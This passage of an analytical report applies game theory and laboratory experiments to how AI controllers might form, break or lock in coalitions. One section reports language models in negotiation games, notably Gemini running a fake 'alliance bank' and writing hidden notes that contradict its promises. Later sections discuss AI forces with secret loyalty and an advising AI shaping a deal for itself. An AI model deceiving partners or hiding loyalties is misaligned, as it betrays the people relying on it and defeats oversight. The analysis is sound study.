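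AI controllers would probably contribute both kinds of resources. Data centres, robot factories and trained models remain with whoever built them, and a controller can use the same software against any number of opponents. A missile can be fired only once, and a secret flaw in an opponent's software loses much of its value when the first attack reveals it. A controller that foresees a second fight would want to supply the factories and let its partner supply the missiles. The coalition might then fight hard against the outsiders while its members argued constantly over who had to use up their own resources.

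Esteban and Sákovics found in earlier work that two parties can form an alliance if they divide the prize peacefully, in the proportions that a fight between them would produce, at least when the third party is much weaker than the two together. Weak outsiders would therefore help only controllers who can be sure of dividing the winnings peacefully. Garfinkel (2004), in *Stable alliance formation in distributional conflict*, allows the winning allies to use the prize for joint production. According to Esteban and Sákovics, an earlier version of that work found alliances only in large economies, which gives little reason to expect one among just three controllers.

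### Former allies in the laboratory

People do not always behave as these models predict. Ke and colleagues ran the contest in a Munich laboratory in 2010 with 240 students, and the first version of *Brothers in arms* reports the results in detail. In most sessions each student kept the role of A, B or C and played 12 rounds for a prize of 450 tokens, worth €10. The computer drew new partners every round, and the students could not talk or learn who their partners were. In some sessions the winning allies split the prize equally, and in others they had to fight for it. A separate group of 24 students fought in pairs for the same prize without ever having been allies.

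The table shows average spending in the last six rounds, in tokens.

| Who spends | Theory | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two allies together, equal split to follow | 50 | 148 |
| C against them | 100 | 137 |
| Two allies together, fight to follow | 18 | 134 |
| C against them | 72 | 165 |
| Each former ally in the later fight | 112.5 | 172 |
| Each stranger in the same kind of fight | 112.5 | 180 |

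Everyone spent much more than the theory predicts, as people usually do in such experiments, perhaps because they enjoy winning. They did respond to money, since effort roughly doubled when the experimenters doubled the prize in some sessions. But allies who knew they would fight each other later spent almost as much against C as allies who would share the prize, and the difference could have been due to chance.

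Once C was out of the way, each ally spent more than twice as much against its partner as it had spent against C. The small difference between former allies and strangers could again be due to chance. Judging by the averages, an ally who had to fight afterwards lost roughly 43 tokens per round, while an ally who could share gained about as much.

The revised paper differs on both points. *Brothers in Arms* (Konrad, Ke and Morath, 2012) finds that former allies fight each other harder than strangers do, and that allies who expect this fight put less into the joint effort. According to *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), a Max Planck Society announcement about the published version, even allies with a peaceful split provided, between them, only half as much effort as the lone player. In the first version, they had provided slightly more.

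The first version found no difference between former allies and strangers, but this is weak evidence because it included only 24 strangers. Neither version shows former allies spending significantly less against each other than strangers do. Some former allies may have tried to spend less. In the 2010 questionnaire, 37.5% of them agreed that they had kept their effort low so that both players would earn more, compared with 16.7% of strangers. These intentions had little effect on average, partly because many other players spent the maximum. In the early rounds, players fought harder against a partner who had fought hard against C, apparently because that effort made the partner look dangerous.

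*Brothers in arms* forced the allies either to share or to fight. *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) let 282 students choose over 24 rounds. After beating C, each ally voted to split the prize or to fight for all of it, and a single vote to fight started a fight nine times out of ten. In some sessions the peaceful split was 70% to 30%, and the computer randomly chose which ally got the smaller share. In others, the allies had to declare before fighting C whether they intended to split or fight, either privately to the experimenters or publicly to everyone in their group, but they could still vote differently afterward.

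| Peaceful split on offer | Individual votes to fight | Winning alliances that ended in a fight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| 70/30 | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Equal, after private declarations | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal, after public declarations | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Players who voted to fight could expect to earn less than if they had accepted the split. Former allies spent an average of 165 tokens each on these fights, so an equal chance at 450 left them with about 60 on average. The equal split was worth 225, and even the 30% share was worth 135. Ke and colleagues suggest that players care about doing better than their partner as well as about their own payoff, which would explain why an unfair split provoked so many fights between equally strong players.

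Three-quarters of the alliances that were offered an equal split stayed peaceful, more than the pessimistic view in the last section might suggest. But these alliances had only two members. If each member of a coalition independently had a 13.6% chance of choosing to fight, and one such choice were enough to start a fight, the risk would be about 35% with three members and 52% with five. A coalition of AI controllers would need an arrangement that one dissatisfied member could not break.

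Promises of peace made no measurable difference. When declarations were public, 89% of the allies declared for a peaceful split, but fights were about as common as without declarations. Roughly one decision in ten was a vote to fight by someone who had publicly declared for peace. But a public declaration for fighting made the partner spend about 31 fewer tokens against C. The students seem to have believed threats more readily than promises. They had some reason to, since a selfish player had little to gain by announcing a fight.

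A player who had spent 100 tokens more than its partner against C was also about 10 percentage points more likely to vote for a fight. When a fight broke out, both sides spent more on it if their earlier contributions had been unequal. A controller that believed its models had won the war for the coalition might find an equal split as insulting as some students found a 30% share.

The 70/30 split also affected the first contest. Allies offered an equal split each spent around 54 tokens against C, while those facing the 70/30 split each spent about 17 fewer. Here the expectation of a later fight did weaken the alliance, as the theory predicts. *Alliances in the shadow of conflict* (2015), the version that appeared two years later, repeats this finding in its abstract, along with those on promises and unequal contributions.

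The experiments are a poor guide to how far governments would go, because the students in Munich risked only a few euros against anonymous partners. The random matching also deliberately removed any reason to build a reputation, whereas controllers would know whom they were dealing with. Controllers might also be more careful than the students, because they could lose a country. The experiments are more useful for comparing arrangements. A split that looked unfair more than doubled the number of fights, while an unenforceable promise hardly changed it.

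### Language models that make and break alliances

Players who can talk and choose their own partners might build more trust. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate freely between moves, and no rule makes them keep their promises. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) analysed online games between people and found that a friendship two seasons old had a 35% chance of ending. Between players who had helped each other for ten or more seasons, the chance of betrayal was 23%. Long cooperation may not be the reason for the lower rate, since the pairs that lasted may have been more trustworthy from the start. Only 7% of conflicts that had lasted two seasons ended in reconciliation, and 5% of those that had lasted more than ten.

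Language models can now play complete games of Diplomacy without special training, and larger models tend to play better. Developers have also built games to test how models treat their allies. In lechmazur's *Elimination Game*, models talk in public and in private, form alliances and vote one another out until two remain. The eliminated players then choose the winner, so a finalist needs the votes of models it may have betrayed. This rule gives even a purely selfish player some reason to treat its allies well. Members of a coalition formed to exclude outsiders would have no such reason once they could eliminate their partners for good.

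Betrayed players have no such vote in So Long Sucker, a game invented in 1950 by Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik. According to *So Long Sucker* (2024), an analysis of how the game ends, each of four players starts with chips of one colour, and the last remaining player wins. The number of chips a player holds is a poor guide to their chances, and a player with none left can still win. Players need allies to get far, but only one player can win.

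In January 2026, the LessWrong post *So Long Sucker* reported 162 games between language models, with 15,736 decisions. The models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, none of them close to the frontier of late 2026. In short games, with 3 chips per player and about 17 turns, GPT-OSS won 67% of the time and Gemini 9%. In longer games, with 7 chips per player and about 54 turns, Gemini won 90% and GPT-OSS 10%.

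Gemini often won the long games by proposing what it called an "alliance bank". It offered to hold other players' chips and promised to return them, then declared the bank closed. The models could also write notes that their opponents did not see. In 107 cases these notes contradicted what a model told the others, for example when it planned to betray a player while offering that player an alliance. GPT-OSS wrote no notes in its 146 games, so this count does not show how often its promises were insincere.

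The post concludes that deception increases with ability and that short tests hide it. The results support only the narrower claim that the winner changed when the game became longer. One reader pointed out that Gemini's opponents were small, freely downloadable models. In the reader's own game, Kimi kept losing track of who held which chips and announced eliminations that had not happened. Gemini may have won the long games largely because it could still follow them.

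In 16 games between four copies of Gemini, no copy proposed an alliance bank. They discussed a "rotation protocol" for taking fair turns, which came up 377 times by the post's count, and each position won about a quarter of the games. According to the post, this is evidence that Gemini exploits weak opponents but cooperates with equals that it expects to cooperate in return.

The even win rates are not evidence of cooperation, because four identical players in a game with one winner should each win about a quarter of the time even if they cheat constantly. The absence of banks and the frequent talk of turn-taking are better evidence. But copies of one model differ from its usual opponents in several ways. They are equally skilled, tend to make the same proposals, and may be harder to fool with a trick they would use themselves. Games between Gemini and a different model of equal strength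 could separate these explanations.

Players in So Long Sucker also cannot settle and share the prize, because the rules allow only one winner. A model that never betrays anyone will usually lose. The betrayals therefore show that models can plan and hide a betrayal when the rules reward it, but not how often they would do so if they could share the prize instead, as the students in Munich could.

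## The view that the coalition shrinks to a core nobody can profitably break

After beating C, each student in Munich had only one partner left to attack. In a coalition of three, two members who turn on the third must then face each other, and the weaker one may be the next victim. If the weaker member foresees this, it will refuse to join the attack. A coalition could therefore stop shrinking before it reaches a single survivor, even if all its members are selfish and no promise binds them.

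### Self-enforcing coalitions

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin worked out this idea for dictatorships in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. Each member of a group has a fixed amount of power. Any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest with almost no loss to themselves, and those they expel lose everything for good. In the simplest version, the remaining members divide the prize in proportion to their power. Everyone therefore wants to stay in the group and wants it to be small.

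A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no part of it can gain by expelling the rest, so that it needs no outside authority to hold it together. Whether an expulsion pays depends on whether the attackers would be safe from one another afterwards, so the definition starts with the smallest group and works upwards:

1. One member alone is always self-enforcing, because nobody is left to expel it.
2. Two members are self-enforcing only if they are exactly equal. Otherwise the stronger one holds more than half and expels the other.
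3. In a larger group, look at every subgroup that holds more than half of the power. If one of them is self-enforcing, it can safely expel everyone else. If none is, the whole group is self-enforcing.

Suppose a company has power 3 and two governments have 4 and 5. The total is 12, so expelling a member takes more than 6, which any two of them have together but none has alone. The governments could expel the company, but the stronger government would then hold 5 of the remaining 9 and expel the weaker one. The weaker government therefore refuses. The company refuses to join either government for the same reason, so all three stay.

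If an outsider with power 10 joins them, the three hold 12 of the new total of 22, so they can expel it and remain safe from one another afterwards. The outsider has less than half the total, so it cannot win alone. It also cannot save itself by offering two of them an alliance, because it would hold more than half the power in any smaller group and could then expel its new partners.

| Powers in the group | Needed to expel | What happens |
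|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | more than 4.5 | 5 expels 4 |
| 3, 4, 5 | more than 6 | All stay |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | more than 11 | 3, 4 and 5 expel 10 |
| 3, 4, 8 | more than 7.5 | 8 expels both others |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | more than 7 | 2, 3 and 4 expel 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | more than 21 | All stay |

In the group of 2, 3, 4 and 5, any three members could expel the fourth and be safe afterwards. The members with 2, 3 and 4 all do best by expelling the member with 5, since that gives each of them the largest possible share of the remaining power. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in general, unless there are ties, the final coalition is the self-enforcing one with the least total power among those that hold more than half. The outsider with 10 would therefore be better off with less power. If it could visibly give up 8 units and keep 2, it would join the company and the weaker government in expelling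 the stronger government.

An older way to predict who rules is to look for a *minimal winning coalition*, a group that wins but would lose if any member left. In the group of 3, 4 and 5, every pair is a minimal winning coalition, but none forms because none would last. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on dictatorships, Egorov and Sonin (2026) stress that a ruling coalition can be larger than it needs to be and may leave out the most powerful person. They think this fits evidence that African ruling coalitions are fairly large and give ethnic groups roughly proportional representation. It does, but a ruler might also include many groups simply because each could start a rebellion.

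The last row of the table is their account of the struggle to succeed Stalin. With Stalin at 20, the other four dare not act, because Stalin would dominate any smaller group that included him. When Stalin dies, the remaining group of 3, 4, 5 and 10 is no longer stable, and the three weakest (Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin) eliminate Beria, the strongest. The example shows how a death can break up a stable group, but it is a weak test because the numbers are chosen to fit. It also stops too early, with three survivors who should have been safe from one another. By 1958 Khrushchev, the weakest of the three in the example, had removed the other two from power.

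### Small differences in strength

In this model, two controllers are safe only if their power is exactly equal, and a single delivery of chips could end that equality. The weaker one then has a strong interest in finding a third. For example, a government with power 4 facing one with power 5 would be much safer if a company with power 3 joined them, so it has a reason to share its AI with an outsider. The stronger government has a reason to strike before this happens.

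Acemoglu and colleagues infer that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. When members are nearly but not exactly equal, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are self-enforcing, so four, five or six controllers would shrink to three, and eight would shrink to seven. Here a third controller makes the other two safer, contrary to Seth Herd's view that each additional controller makes an attack more likely.

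Egorov and Sonin show that the stable sizes are different when members have exactly equal power. Groups of 1, 2, 4 and 8 are stable, but a group of three is not, because two members can expel the third and neither can then expel the other. In this report's opening example, the two governments and the company hold exactly 18% each, so any two of them would expel the third. If they held 17.9%, 18% and 18.1%, all three would stay. Nobody could measure an AI developer's power that precisely, so the model cannot predict whether real controllers would expel a member or stay together.

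Uncertainty about who is stronger also weakens the protection the three give one another. The weaker government refuses to attack the company because it knows it would be next. But if the three are nearly equal and neither government knows which of the two is stronger, each expects an even chance of ending up with everything. That chance is worth half the prize on average, compared with about a third if all three stay, so both governments have a reason to attack the company unless they strongly dislike risk. Overconfidence would have the same effect.

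### How much depends on a certain victory

The model's harshest assumption is that any majority, however slim, wins for certain. If a controller's chance of winning instead equals its share of the power, as in the contests of the last section, a government with 5 has five chances in nine of defeating a government with 4. The winner takes everything, so fighting would get the stronger government five-ninths of the prize on average, which is the share it already has in peace. Any loss from fighting then makes peace better for both. Two unequal controllers can therefore coexist if a small advantage in AI gives only a small advantage in battle, but they are in danger if it lets one side disable the other's defences completely.

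Defence could also be easier than attack. Suppose an expulsion takes more than 60% of the group's power. The stronger government holds 56% when it is alone with the weaker one, so it cannot expel it, and the two are safe together. Since they hold 75% of the power of all three, they are now free to expel the company, which had been safe only because the governments feared each other.

The same thing happens whenever something makes the last two members safe from each other. Nuclear weapons could do this if each government would lose more than it could gain from a war with the other, but would lose little by attacking the company. A binding promise between the governments could also do it. An agreement that protects two controllers from each other may therefore endanger a third that isn't party to it, so in this model it matters a great deal who signs first. Whether AI could make such promises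 binding is a separate question.

The reasoning changes when expelling a member takes real effort. Sánchez-Pagés (2007), in *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Contests*, studies players who form groups before they enter a contest. In the three-player contest of the last section, an equal split among everyone gives each player 0.33v. A player who leaves gets 0.44v if the other two stay together and split what they win, but only 0.11v if the group breaks up and all three fight alone. Sánchez-Pagés finds the same pattern in larger groups. If the rest of a group would stay intact when someone leaves, the only stable outcome is for everyone to fight alone. If the group would collapse, peace among everyone can last, as long as the members' interests do not conflict too strongly.

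When players instead commit one at a time, peace can fail if all but the first have little to fight about. The first player can then safely stay out, because the others will prefer staying together to starting a free-for-all. Examples with intermediate levels of rivalry ended in peace, while very strong rivalry led to a free-for-all. Moderate distrust among the remaining members can therefore discourage anyone from leaving, much as it discourages the governments from attacking the company.

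### Buying off an attacker

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a threatened member cannot give up resources to be spared or call for help. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch 2010), a survey of alliance models, describes one from the 1980s by Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook in which states can cede resources to one another. In that model, a state survives if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition. This changes the result for the group of 3, 4, 5 and 10. All four survive, because the 10 wins with any one of the others and the other three win together without it. A member with power 1 in a group with 3, 4 and 5 would not survive, because its support would never decide who wins.

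If the two governments threaten the company, it can stop the attack by giving 1 of its 3 units to the stronger government. That government then has 6, half of the total, and no longer needs an ally to be safe. Niou and Ordeshook assume that leaders never seek more than half, so the stronger government would stop there. But a controller that wanted everything would need only a tiny further gain. The transfer would then have delayed the attack briefly and brought the attacker close to complete control.

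A threatened controller could not count on outside help either, because the coalition would already have defeated the outsiders. But if some outsiders kept enough power to decide a later contest between two controllers, the weaker controller would have a reason to protect them.

### When one member grows

The basic model treats power as fixed, which suits a group of generals better than a group of AI developers. If the stronger government's power grows while that of the other two does not, it can take everything once it passes 7, their combined power. Starting from 5 and growing 5% a month, it would take about seven months to do so.

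The company and the weaker government could try to stop the stronger government while they still hold a majority. But once they expel it, the weaker government will expel the company. The company loses everything whichever government wins, so it has no reason to help. This same fear of being expelled next had kept the three together. The weaker government could solve the problem by giving the company half a unit, which would leave each with 3.5. The two would then be safe together, but only if both could verify that they were exactly equal.

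A controller might also gain on the others by taking a larger share of an expelled member's power. Egorov and Sonin assume that the survivors divide this power in proportion to their own, so their relative strength does not change. If the three expel the outsider with 10 and each can seize what it is able to, the stronger government needs just over 6 of those 10 units to hold a majority of all the power. Who physically occupies the outsider's data centres could therefore matter more than any agreement about how to share them.

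### A ruler and the allies who could rebel

Once one controller is clearly ahead, the coalition begins to look like a dictator and a group of powerful supporters. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) studies a dictator who can use the position to gain power at the allies' expense, and allies who threaten a coup to prevent it. This can lead to a contested dictatorship, in which the allies can still threaten the dictator, or an established one, in which the dictator has become too strong for them.

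*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) explains when such a threat is credible. Suppose a ruler needs 60% of a country's power to stay in office but has only 10%. The ruler recruits allies with another 50% and promises them a share of the benefits of governing. No court can enforce this promise, so the only punishment for breaking it is a rebellion in favour of a challenger.

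The remaining 40% of the country's power is outside the ruling coalition. A challenger who has all of it needs another 20% from the ruler's allies, or two-fifths of their power. If the ruler had 30% instead of 10%, the allies would hold only 30%, and the challenger would need allies with two-thirds of that power to defect. A stronger ruler is therefore safer, even if still unable to govern alone.

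Each ally wants to rebel only if enough others do. Boix and Svolik assume that the allies receive slightly different private impressions of what the challenger is offering. An undecided ally thinks that any level of support for the rebellion is equally likely, so if two-fifths of the allies must defect, it sees a 40% chance of failure. Suppose loyalty pays 10 if the ruler survives, and a failed rebel loses 10 from the ruler's punishment. Staying loyal is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, and rebelling is worth the challenger's offer minus 0.4 × 10, so the ally rebels if the offer looks better than 8. If two-thirds must defect, the offer has to look better than about 13.3, which is more than the ruler pays. Increasing the punishment deters the ally exactly as much as an equal increase in pay, so a ruler who can punish easily has less need to share.

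The ruler also knows more than the allies, because only the ruler can see whether it is a good year, with benefits to divide, or a crisis, with none. A ruler who wants to keep everything can announce a crisis in a good year. The allies cannot distinguish a real crisis from theft, so they must threaten to rebel in both cases, and an honest ruler may fall because of a bad year.

A council that regularly shows the allies the accounts removes this problem. The allies need to rebel only if the ruler withholds their share or bypasses the council. The ruler benefits too, because with a council, keeping the promise makes a long time in office more likely. The table applies Boix and Svolik's formulas to an invented case in which four years in five are good and the allies are due half of the benefits in a good year. It shows the minimum chance of a successful rebellion needed to make the ruler keep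 the promise.

| How the ruler values a benefit next year, compared with the same benefit now | Chance of success needed without a council | With a council |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 42% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 71% | 54% |

With a council, a weaker threat of rebellion is enough to make a bargain possible, but some threat is still necessary. If a rebellion has no chance of success, even a very patient ruler gains by cheating. Boix and Svolik add that a ruler who is strong from the start needs fewer allies and so has less to gain by cheating them. Their prediction that power-sharing breaks down therefore applies most clearly to a ruler who grows stronger after the bargain.

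They find support for this in the history of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's main decision-making body. It generally followed its rules on membership and agenda until Stalin's purges of 1936–38. After that, Stalin took the main decisions with a small group he chose. Between 1950 and 1952, when he was ill and often away from Moscow, the rest of that group began to meet regularly again, about 40 times a year, with committees and clear procedures. The written rules hardly changed after the purges, which is good evidence that the balance of power made the difference.

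Formal institutions also appear to protect against only some dangers. The Loop's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow* reports that ruling parties and legislatures reduce coups that replace a dictator but keep the regime, and have a negligible effect on coups that change it. A council of controllers might likewise prevent quarrels over who leads it but fail to stop a member who wants to abolish it.

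### Allies with automated forces

The allies' threat depends on forces that will obey them. In the earlier example, the ruler has 30% of the power and the allies have another 30%. Suppose half of the allies' power consists of AI-run forces that secretly obey the ruler, a hidden loyalty of the kind Forethought describes. The ruler then commands 45%, and everyone else has 55%, less than the 60% needed to govern. No rebellion can install a new ruler, even if every ally joins it. The allies could still make the country ungovernable by withdrawing their support, but only while the ruler still needs them.

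The other controllers might not know that power had shifted. A dictator who appoints loyalists or creates a new paramilitary unit usually does so openly, so the other leaders can react. Changing how a model is trained could shift just as much power without moving any weapons. A council that reviewed only budgets and appointments would miss the change, so the controllers would need some way to inspect one another's models and use of computing power.

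An ally with its own AI and weapons may find it easier to rebel than a general would, because it does not have to win over officers who are waiting to see what the others do. In a coalition of three, a single defection may also decide the outcome. Automation could therefore make the threat of rebellion more credible, as long as each ally actually controls its own systems.

Power-sharing requires a credible threat to the ruler, but the ruler must also believe that allies who receive their share will stay loyal. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) argues that commanders of a professional army can make both the threat and the promise of loyalty credible, so a dictator facing them does best to accept institutions that require consultation. An automated force might make only the threat credible. If it does whatever one person orders, that person can promise loyalty and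 later order an attack, with no officers who might object.

Developers could train military AI to refuse to take part in any coup. This would make a sudden attack on the ruler less likely, but it would also remove the allies' only way to punish a ruler who broke the bargain. Unless the systems also refused to help such a ruler, the allies would be safer from one another but more exposed to the ruler.

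## The view that the controllers will settle and make it permanent

In the models so far, a controller is safe only while somebody can still punish whoever attacks it. Some writers expect advanced AI to remove this condition. Controllers could build an enforcer AI, hand it their weapons, and rely on it to guarantee each a share of the future. Each would give up its chance of winning everything, but most people would rather have half of an enormous prize than toss a coin for all of it.

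### Trading weapons for guaranteed shares

The essay *freeing thucydides*, posted in July 2026, makes this case most directly. Its title refers to the Thucydides trap, the idea that a rising power and the established power it threatens tend to go to war. The essay credits Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, with the idea that AI could end such traps.

The argument starts from the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe. The same problem stops rivals from disarming, even though both could then spend the money on other things. Inside a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes whoever breaks them. States have occasionally created such an enforcer over themselves, as the American states did when they gave a federal government control of military force. The great powers have never trusted a global institution enough to give it that role.

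An AI in control of weapons might come with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. In the earlier example of shifting power, such an AI could make A keep giving B its share after A had become stronger.

A settlement would require AI systems that can construct the deal and leaders who trust them. A government might forbid its AI to bargain, but its leaders could still negotiate in person or use a different AI. The systems would also need to check one another's honesty well enough, though not perfectly. As for trust, the essay's author expects AI to be running much of the army and the economy by then. The systems a leader already depends on would negotiate the deal and explain its advantages, and might later enforce it. The leader would only have to prefer the deal to a preemptive war, or to being hopelessly outgunned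 within months.

This plausibly explains why leaders would agree, but it is a less convincing reason to think they should. If the same AI advises a leader, negotiates for the leader and then holds the weapons, it has ample opportunity to shape the deal for its own benefit.

One reader replied that the essay leaves out an obvious alternative, in which a controller that is unsure of winning may find the uncertainty intolerable as the stakes rise, and everything "ends in fire" before anyone signs a deal. The reader asked whether AI would improve coordination faster than it increased the risk of somebody taking everything. The author concedes that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but thinks that higher stakes also put more pressure on rivals to negotiate, and that if one of them came close to a decisive advantage, the others would bargain or threaten while they still could.

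The example of shifting power gives a rough idea of how soon the enforcer must be ready. B can fight now, which is worth 4.0 to it, or wait one period, after which A will be much stronger. Suppose the two have started to build an enforcer that will guarantee each of them half the benefits, and that they share the benefits equally in the meantime. B's future from the next period on is worth 5.0 if the enforcer is ready by then, but only 1.0 if it isn't. B should wait only if it thinks the enforcer has at least a 72% chance of being ready in time, or 58% if A lets B have all the benefits in the meantime. A must also be unable to halt the project once A is ahead, because it would then rather dictate terms. The reader's objection is therefore serious whenever power can shift faster than rivals can build and test an enforcer.

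### What a guaranteed share is worth

How much the controllers would gain from a deal depends on how they feel about risk. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example with the United States and China. Each starts with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both agree that each is equally likely to win.

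The paper assumes *logarithmic utility*, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same. If 1 unit has a value of 0, then 10 units have a value of 1, 100 units a value of 2, and 10,000 units a value of 4. An even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or 1 unit therefore has a value of 2. Each power values that gamble as much as 100 units for certain, while an equal split would give it 5,000.

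If a power's chance of winning is p, the gamble is worth 4p to it. An equal split gives it 5,000 units, which are worth about 3.7, so it will accept the split unless its chance of winning is above about 0.92. The same is true of the other power, so by this reasoning both should accept an equal split as long as each has a chance of winning between about 0.08 and 0.92.

The result changes greatly if the powers mind risk less. With *linear utility*, twice as many resources are worth twice as much. The gamble is then worth about 5,000 units, the same as an equal split, so a deal only saves what a conflict would have destroyed. The first row of the table is Forethought's case, and the other rows apply the same method to different assumptions.

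| How each power values resources | What the even gamble is worth, in certain units | Total gain from a deal | Odds at which both accept an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmically | 100 | 9,800 | 0.08 to 0.92 |
| By their square root | 2,550 | 4,900 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Linearly, and conflict destroys nothing | 5,000 | 0 | 0.50 only |
| Linearly, and conflict destroys 1,000 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

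The last row is Fearon's bargaining range again. The extra gain in the first two rows comes entirely from insurance, because each power gives up some of what it would have if it wins to have more if it loses.

Risk aversion also makes a deal less vulnerable to misjudgement. If each power overconfidently believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each demands at least 3,981 units under logarithmic utility. These demands total less than 10,000, so an equal split still satisfies both. With linear utility and 1,000 units of damage, a deal becomes impossible once each believes its chance is above about 56%.

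The row that applies depends on who the controllers are. A president who wants safety and comfort for a country may care little about the difference between one galaxy and two. Someone who believes that twice as many happy lives are twice as good, or an AI that wants to produce as much of something as possible, may value resources almost linearly. The optimistic view is therefore stronger for human leaders with ordinary ambitions than for zealots or AI systems with their own goals.

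The figure of 100 also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the gamble would be worth 1,000. Each power would much rather share future growth and have 5,000 units than gamble, but it would rather gamble than give up that growth and stay at 10. In this model, a pact that froze both powers where they are now would stop the race only if the race had at least an even chance of leaving both with only 1 unit.

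The same reasoning suggests that, with three controllers, each has some protection from the other two. Suppose each has an equal claim on the 10,000 units, so a settlement gives each 3,333. Two of them could instead attack the third and, if they won, take 5,000 each. If losing would leave them with 1 unit each, then under logarithmic utility the attack is worthwhile only if their chance of winning is above 95%. With linear utility and no damage from fighting, a chance above two-thirds is enough. Cautious controllers might therefore leave alone a rival that bolder ones would attack, unless they were almost certain to defeat it.

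### Why an early deal is worth more

The gain from insurance disappears once everyone knows who will win. Forethought compares this to trying to insure a house that lightning has already struck. The table shows how the gain changes under logarithmic utility as one power pulls ahead.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least the other will accept | Total gain from a deal |
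|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.80 | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Some deal is always possible while the result is in doubt, but it becomes more one-sided as the leader's chance of winning rises. When that chance is 0.99, the leader insists on at least 91% of everything.

Forethought also proves that waiting to make a deal reduces the gain on average, whatever the current odds. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 0.80, and news due next year is equally likely to raise it to 0.99 or lower it to 0.61. A deal today would gain 8,409. A deal next year would gain 879 if the leader's chance rose and 9,688 if it fell, an average of about 5,280. The average is lower than today's gain because a rise in the leader's chance would reduce the gain by more than an equal fall would increase it.

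The leader might still prefer to wait. If the powers always divided the gain equally, waiting would be worth as much to the leader as a guaranteed 7,000 units or so, compared with about 5,800 from a deal now. For the weaker power, waiting would be worth about 1,470, compared with 4,200 from a deal now. The weaker power can solve this by offering the leader 7,500 now and keeping 2,500, which leaves both better off than waiting would.

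All this holds only if the deal lasts, and a party is most likely to regret a deal made early. If the powers agree to an equal split when they are equally likely to win, and one of them later has a 99% chance of winning, breaking the agreement is worth 9,120 to that power and keeping it is worth 5,000. Forethought suggests several ways to keep the parties from breaking the agreement. They could grow at the same pace so that no single violation is decisive. Each could install AI systems that would punish it for violations, or they could jointly build an impartial military controlled by an AI. They could also merge some of their functions, as European countries did with trade policy and currency, until neither could easily do without the other. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

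In late 2026, governments are a long way from such a deal. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) says a grand bargain may be too ambitious because the two countries cannot yet agree on which risks are most serious. Singer thinks they can cooperate without trust or consensus, but warns that rules based only on today's common ground could soon become obsolete. In December, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), a Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* article, argued that a binding treaty on the pace of AI development was unlikely for now and proposed an international body to set standards instead.

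These articles are about slowing or regulating AI, which requires less of governments than dividing the future between them would. Their pessimism doesn't refute *freeing thucydides*, which expects leaders to give up their weapons only when the alternative looks dire. But it does reveal a timing problem, because a deal is worth most while the odds are still even, and leaders may not take the idea seriously until one of them is clearly ahead.

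### Spite and goals that cannot be shared

Conflicting goals alone do not prevent a settlement. Two controllers who want incompatible things could hold the kind of lottery Powell discusses, and an enforcer could make the loser accept the result.

The essay allows one exception, for controllers who value each other's losses for their own sake and so don't see war's destruction as purely a loss. It treats this case as fairly contrived. Extreme spite may well be rare, but milder spite also narrows the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war. Suppose each side counts every unit the other has as a loss of s units to itself. The range then shrinks from 2c, where c is each side's direct loss from war, to 2c × (1 − s)/(1 + s). If c is a tenth of the prize, the range is 0.20 without spite, about 0.07 when s is 0.5, and zero when s is 1.

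Wanting to come out ahead of a rival has the same effect in this formula as wanting to hurt it. The Munich experiments suggest that the wish to come out ahead is common, since students started fights that cost them money, apparently to do better than their partners. Controllers who had competed for years to be first might feel the same way. If they were strongly risk-averse, they could still gain plenty from a deal, but if they valued resources linearly, they would gain little, because rivalry would offset part of the saving.

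All-or-nothing goals make a settlement difficult for a different reason. A guaranteed half of the world is useless as insurance to a ruler who wants to be the only ruler. Such a ruler would still prefer a lottery to a war, but only because a lottery avoids the damage, and the loser would have to hand over everything peacefully. The loser would have more reason to break this agreement than any other, so the enforcer would have to be ready and fully armed before the draw.

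Many stakes are easier to divide than this. A controller may care about its own territory, or about some part of space that its rivals have no use for. Very different goals can even make a settlement easier, for example when one party mainly wants Earth and the other mainly wants raw materials elsewhere.

### A scenario in which three AI systems settle

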